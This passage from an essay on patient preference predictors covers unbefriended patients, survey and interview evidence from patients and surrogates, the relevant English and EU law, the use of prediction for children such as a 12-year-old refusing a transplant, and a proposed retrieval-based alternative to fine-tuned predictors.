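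If a patient has no relatives, a court may appoint a guardian who has never met the patient. Michigan and some other states have no law that automatically gives anyone the role of surrogate, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation's *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care*. If no guardian is appointed, the care team decides, and Howard and colleagues cite evidence that doctors predict patients' wishes even less well than relatives do.

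In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2025), a specialist described how staff reason about such patients. If a patient avoided treatment and did not want to be in hospital, staff assume she would not have sought treatment for a life-ending illness, though they recognise how much they are assuming. The patient may only have been afraid, as Ruth may have been in the imagined case where she avoided hospitals for 20 years. A predictor that was more accurate than these guesses would be an improvement, even if it was less accurate than a typical daughter.

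These patients are also the hardest to predict. One surrogate whom Howard and colleagues interviewed asked how accurate the information about a patient could be if nobody close to her could supply it. People without family or friends may be scarce in surveys and leave few messages on which to train a P4. There would also be nobody to notice if the prediction sounded wrong. Someone independent should therefore look for other evidence and argue against the prediction. When the prediction is uncertain, staff should favour whichever option they can reverse.

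Funer and Hempeler mention a bolder proposal, which would give an accurate "autonomy algorithm" authority to decide for a patient who has no legally authorised surrogate, even if she has family. Even if the algorithm predicts her preferences accurately, somebody must still check the prognosis, notice if she is in distress, and judge whether the model can handle the situation. The proposal also needs much clearer consent than the others. Doctors can respect a patient's choice to have them follow an algorithm, but if she never gave that instruction, the hospital would be ignoring her family because of a program she may never have heard of.

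### What patients and surrogates want

Patients seem to like the idea of a predictor. In a 2016 survey summarised by Refolo and colleagues, David Wendler and colleagues asked 1,169 patients whether they would want one to help with decisions if a car accident left them incapacitated. 78.9% were in favour and 15.2% were against. Supporters thought a predictor could make the treatment they wanted more likely or reduce the burden on their surrogates.

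Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult within the previous three years. Of these, 21 would support using a PPP if it made surrogates more accurate. One recalled her grandmother's saying that "two heads are better than one". A woman deciding for her husband of over 60 years thought it might reassure people that they were not alone. Others felt they already knew the patient's wishes well enough, but recommended a PPP for surrogates who didn't. Surrogates who have known a patient for decades are often wrong, so those who could gain most from a predictor may be the least likely to consult it.

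The sample was small, and clinicians chose whom to approach. The support also depended on a predictor improving accuracy, which none has yet done in practice. Five participants opposed using a PPP even on that condition. The paper's abstract says all five based their decisions on the patient's best interests, but its results section gives that reason for only two, and one of the others feared discrimination by algorithms.

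Of the 26 surrogates interviewed, 24 said that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use a PPP. Howard and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which most patients preferred whatever method predicted their wishes most accurately, even if it was more stressful for their families. They suggest that an advance directive could record how a patient wants others to decide for her, including whether to use a predictor. If her chosen surrogate won't accept that, she can appoint someone else while she still has capacity.

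Five of the surrogates feared that hospitals might use a PPP to deny patients expensive care. Refolo and colleagues found a more favourable version of this idea among the arguments for predictors, which is that avoiding unnecessary treatment would save money. A hospital that saves money whenever the program predicts a refusal has little incentive to check whether those predictions are wrong. Howard and colleagues propose an independent board to oversee the development and use of a PPP.

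Doctors appear more wary. Refolo and colleagues cite a study that sent questionnaires to 200 German anaesthetists and 200 internists and found significant concerns about AI-driven predictors. Letting AI make treatment decisions autonomously was also unpopular in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, where 21 members of hospital advisory councils for patients and families gave it an average score of 1.38 out of 5. These members were mostly white and highly educated, and the question was not about preference predictors. Earp and colleagues say they will publish findings on how accurate a P4 would have to be for patients and relatives to be willing to use it.

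None of these results shows that people would agree to a P4 reading their emails. The 2016 survey was about a predictor in general, eight years before the P4 proposal. A PPP could work from a few facts about Ruth, such as her age and religion, and using them without asking her seems a small intrusion. Training a model on her private letters is a larger one, and the letters also contain things other people told her in confidence. Her daughter could show the doctors a relevant letter without handing over the rest. For anyone who still has capacity, the simplest safeguard is to ask first, as under the P4 proposal, and to respect a refusal even if the prediction would probably be accurate.

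### Predictions and the law

Refolo and colleagues left the medico-legal analysis of predictors to a later study, so the guidance has to come from the general rules in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which Parliament passed two years before researchers first discussed a PPP. A prediction could be evidence of the values that the Act requires decision-makers to consider, though it is not a wish that Ruth expressed. A prediction based on her letters would presumably count for more than one based on her age. A prediction could not bind her doctors as an advance decision does, because only a person with capacity can make an advance decision.

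Ruth also could not have appointed a program to decide for her in England, because a lasting power of attorney over health must go to an individual aged 18 or over. She could have written that she wanted her doctors to consult a predictor, and they would have had to take this into account. If she had nobody for her doctors to consult, the Act would normally require the health service to bring in an independent advocate before giving her serious medical treatment. A prediction could inform the advocate but not replace him.

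Responsibility would probably stay with the people who act on a prediction. The Act protects carers and clinicians from liability if they take reasonable steps to establish that a patient lacks capacity and reasonably believe they are acting in her best interests. It does not protect them from negligence claims. A doctor who stopped a ventilator solely because of an 80% prediction would find it hard to argue that he had considered what the Act requires.

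Families might also have a claim against the manufacturer. A 2024 European Union directive treats software as a product for liability purposes, and member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Predictions made with 80% confidence should be wrong for about one patient in five, so one wrong prediction does not by itself show a defect. The family would have a stronger claim if the model's 80% predictions were right only half the time, but they would still have to show what the patient had wanted.

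The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Health data and data that reveal religious beliefs have extra protection. A hospital can sometimes use such data to provide care without explicit consent, but it can base a solely automated decision on them only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An incapacitated patient cannot give that consent, so a hospital could let a predictor decide alone only if she had consented in advance or such a law allowed it.

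A doctor's signature may not be enough to avoid this rule. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's automated score was an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a loan. If courts applied the same reasoning to hospitals, a strong default might count as an automated decision, while a prediction that a surrogate weighs with other evidence probably would not. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Whether a predictor is high-risk may depend on whether regulators treat it as a medical device, which is unclear for software that predicts a choice instead of a disease.

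### Children and best interests

Children may never have had capacity, so they may have no earlier competent wishes to draw on. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* discusses Hannah, a 12-year-old whose heart has failed after chemotherapy for leukaemia. She will probably die within months without a transplant, but she refuses one and says she won't change her mind. The case resembles that of Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal made the news in 2008. She later accepted the transplant and said at 18 that she was glad she had.

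A predictor for children would estimate what they will think later. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* argues that such an estimate cannot support substituted judgment in the adult sense but could help show what is in a child's best interests. If Hannah would very probably come to regret her refusal, that is a reason against following it, but not a decisive one, because some ethicists think people have a right to be wrong when their decision is well informed and well considered.

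The paper would give prediction the most weight when children have some ability to decide but lack full capacity. It also describes a "digital life model", which would simulate how a person's values might change in different futures. The model would draw on evidence of how similar people expected to react to an event and how they reacted when it happened. This would correct for people's tendency to misjudge their own future feelings, as long as researchers could find people similar enough.

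Consulting a prediction of Hannah's future self has the same bias as interviewing only the survivors of intensive care. The model nearly always predicts the opinion of an adult who had the operation and lived, and she is likely to be glad of it. The paper also warns of preferences that reinforce themselves, as when a treatment makes someone more likely to approve of it. A predictor might be more useful for answering a narrower question that matters to Hannah's best interests, such as whether she would come to accept a transplant or would resist her care for years afterwards.

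### Finding what the patient said

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, would give up prediction for adults too. She argues that if a patient's messages and records contain relevant evidence of what the patient wanted, people should read it directly, because fine-tuning removes the date, the listener and the tone, so a joke can count as much as a considered statement. If they contain no such evidence, she argues, the model relies on its original training data, as Starke and Jox also feared, and becomes a PPP that sounds like the patient. It might, for example, associate ordering Chinese food and watching horror films with refusing life support.

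Earp and colleagues proposed training a P4 more heavily on the most significant texts. Marchegiani replies that if developers already know which texts are significant, they can show those texts to the family. She also rejects the interview study by Park and colleagues as evidence for a fine-tuned P4, because that study put each interview in the model's prompt rather than fine-tuning the model on it.

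Her alternative is a Patient Preference Retriever, which would use vector search. This converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system would convert a question about ventilators in the same way and find the passages closest to it in meaning, even those that don't contain the word "ventilator". It would show them word for word, with their dates and sources, and sort them into those for and against the treatment. The next of kin and the clinicians would then decide what the passages meant.

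This has a clear advantage when there is nothing to find, because the family learns from an empty result that the patient left no evidence, whereas a P4 would still produce an answer. But the argument doesn't cover cases where many small clues are informative together even though each reveals little alone. The small neural network in the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues found patterns of this kind in 20 of each person's decisions. No single decision made the person's priorities explicit, and a relative who read all 20 might not have worked them out. Emails are much messier than those decisions, so it is not yet clear whether a P4 could find such patterns in them.

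Retrieving passages also requires interpretation. Ruth's remark about her cousin could go in the column for treatment, but it was about someone else's life. A search that returned the remark and missed a later letter could mislead her daughter even if every quotation was genuine. Relatives may also interpret the same passages differently. A hospital could use both tools, showing the passages first and then the prediction, with a warning when no relevant passage supports the prediction.

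### Asking while there is time

Before a patient loses capacity, a predictor could also draft an advance directive for her to correct. Earp and colleagues credit this idea to Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style. Two other commentators, Milian and Bhattacharyya, suggested a similar "P4-Assisted Living Will". The patient's corrections would show where the model was wrong, feedback that a predictor cannot get from patients who have already lost capacity.

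When the predictor completes a draft for people to review, they may leave its mistakes in place. It would be safer to ask for their own answers first and then use the predictor to point out apparent conflicts. Ruth could have written her sentence, and the program could then have prompted her to explain how it fitted with her admiration for her cousin.

Funer and Hempeler think digital tools that help people plan their care deserve as much effort as prediction. They cite the commentator Mertes, who suggests that making a P4 accurate enough may take more work than helping people complete directives. But they acknowledge that many attempts to encourage planning have had low uptake, produced little reflection or come at the wrong stage of an illness. The share of American adults with a directive has also hardly changed since 2017, so there is little reason to expect better forms alone to make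 much difference.

The best reason to keep developing predictors is that even a very successful planning tool would not help patients who are already unconscious and left no instructions. This argument is weaker for a P4 that needs interviews or structured choices from the patient, because anyone who can get those from her could also ask what she wants and write down her reasons.
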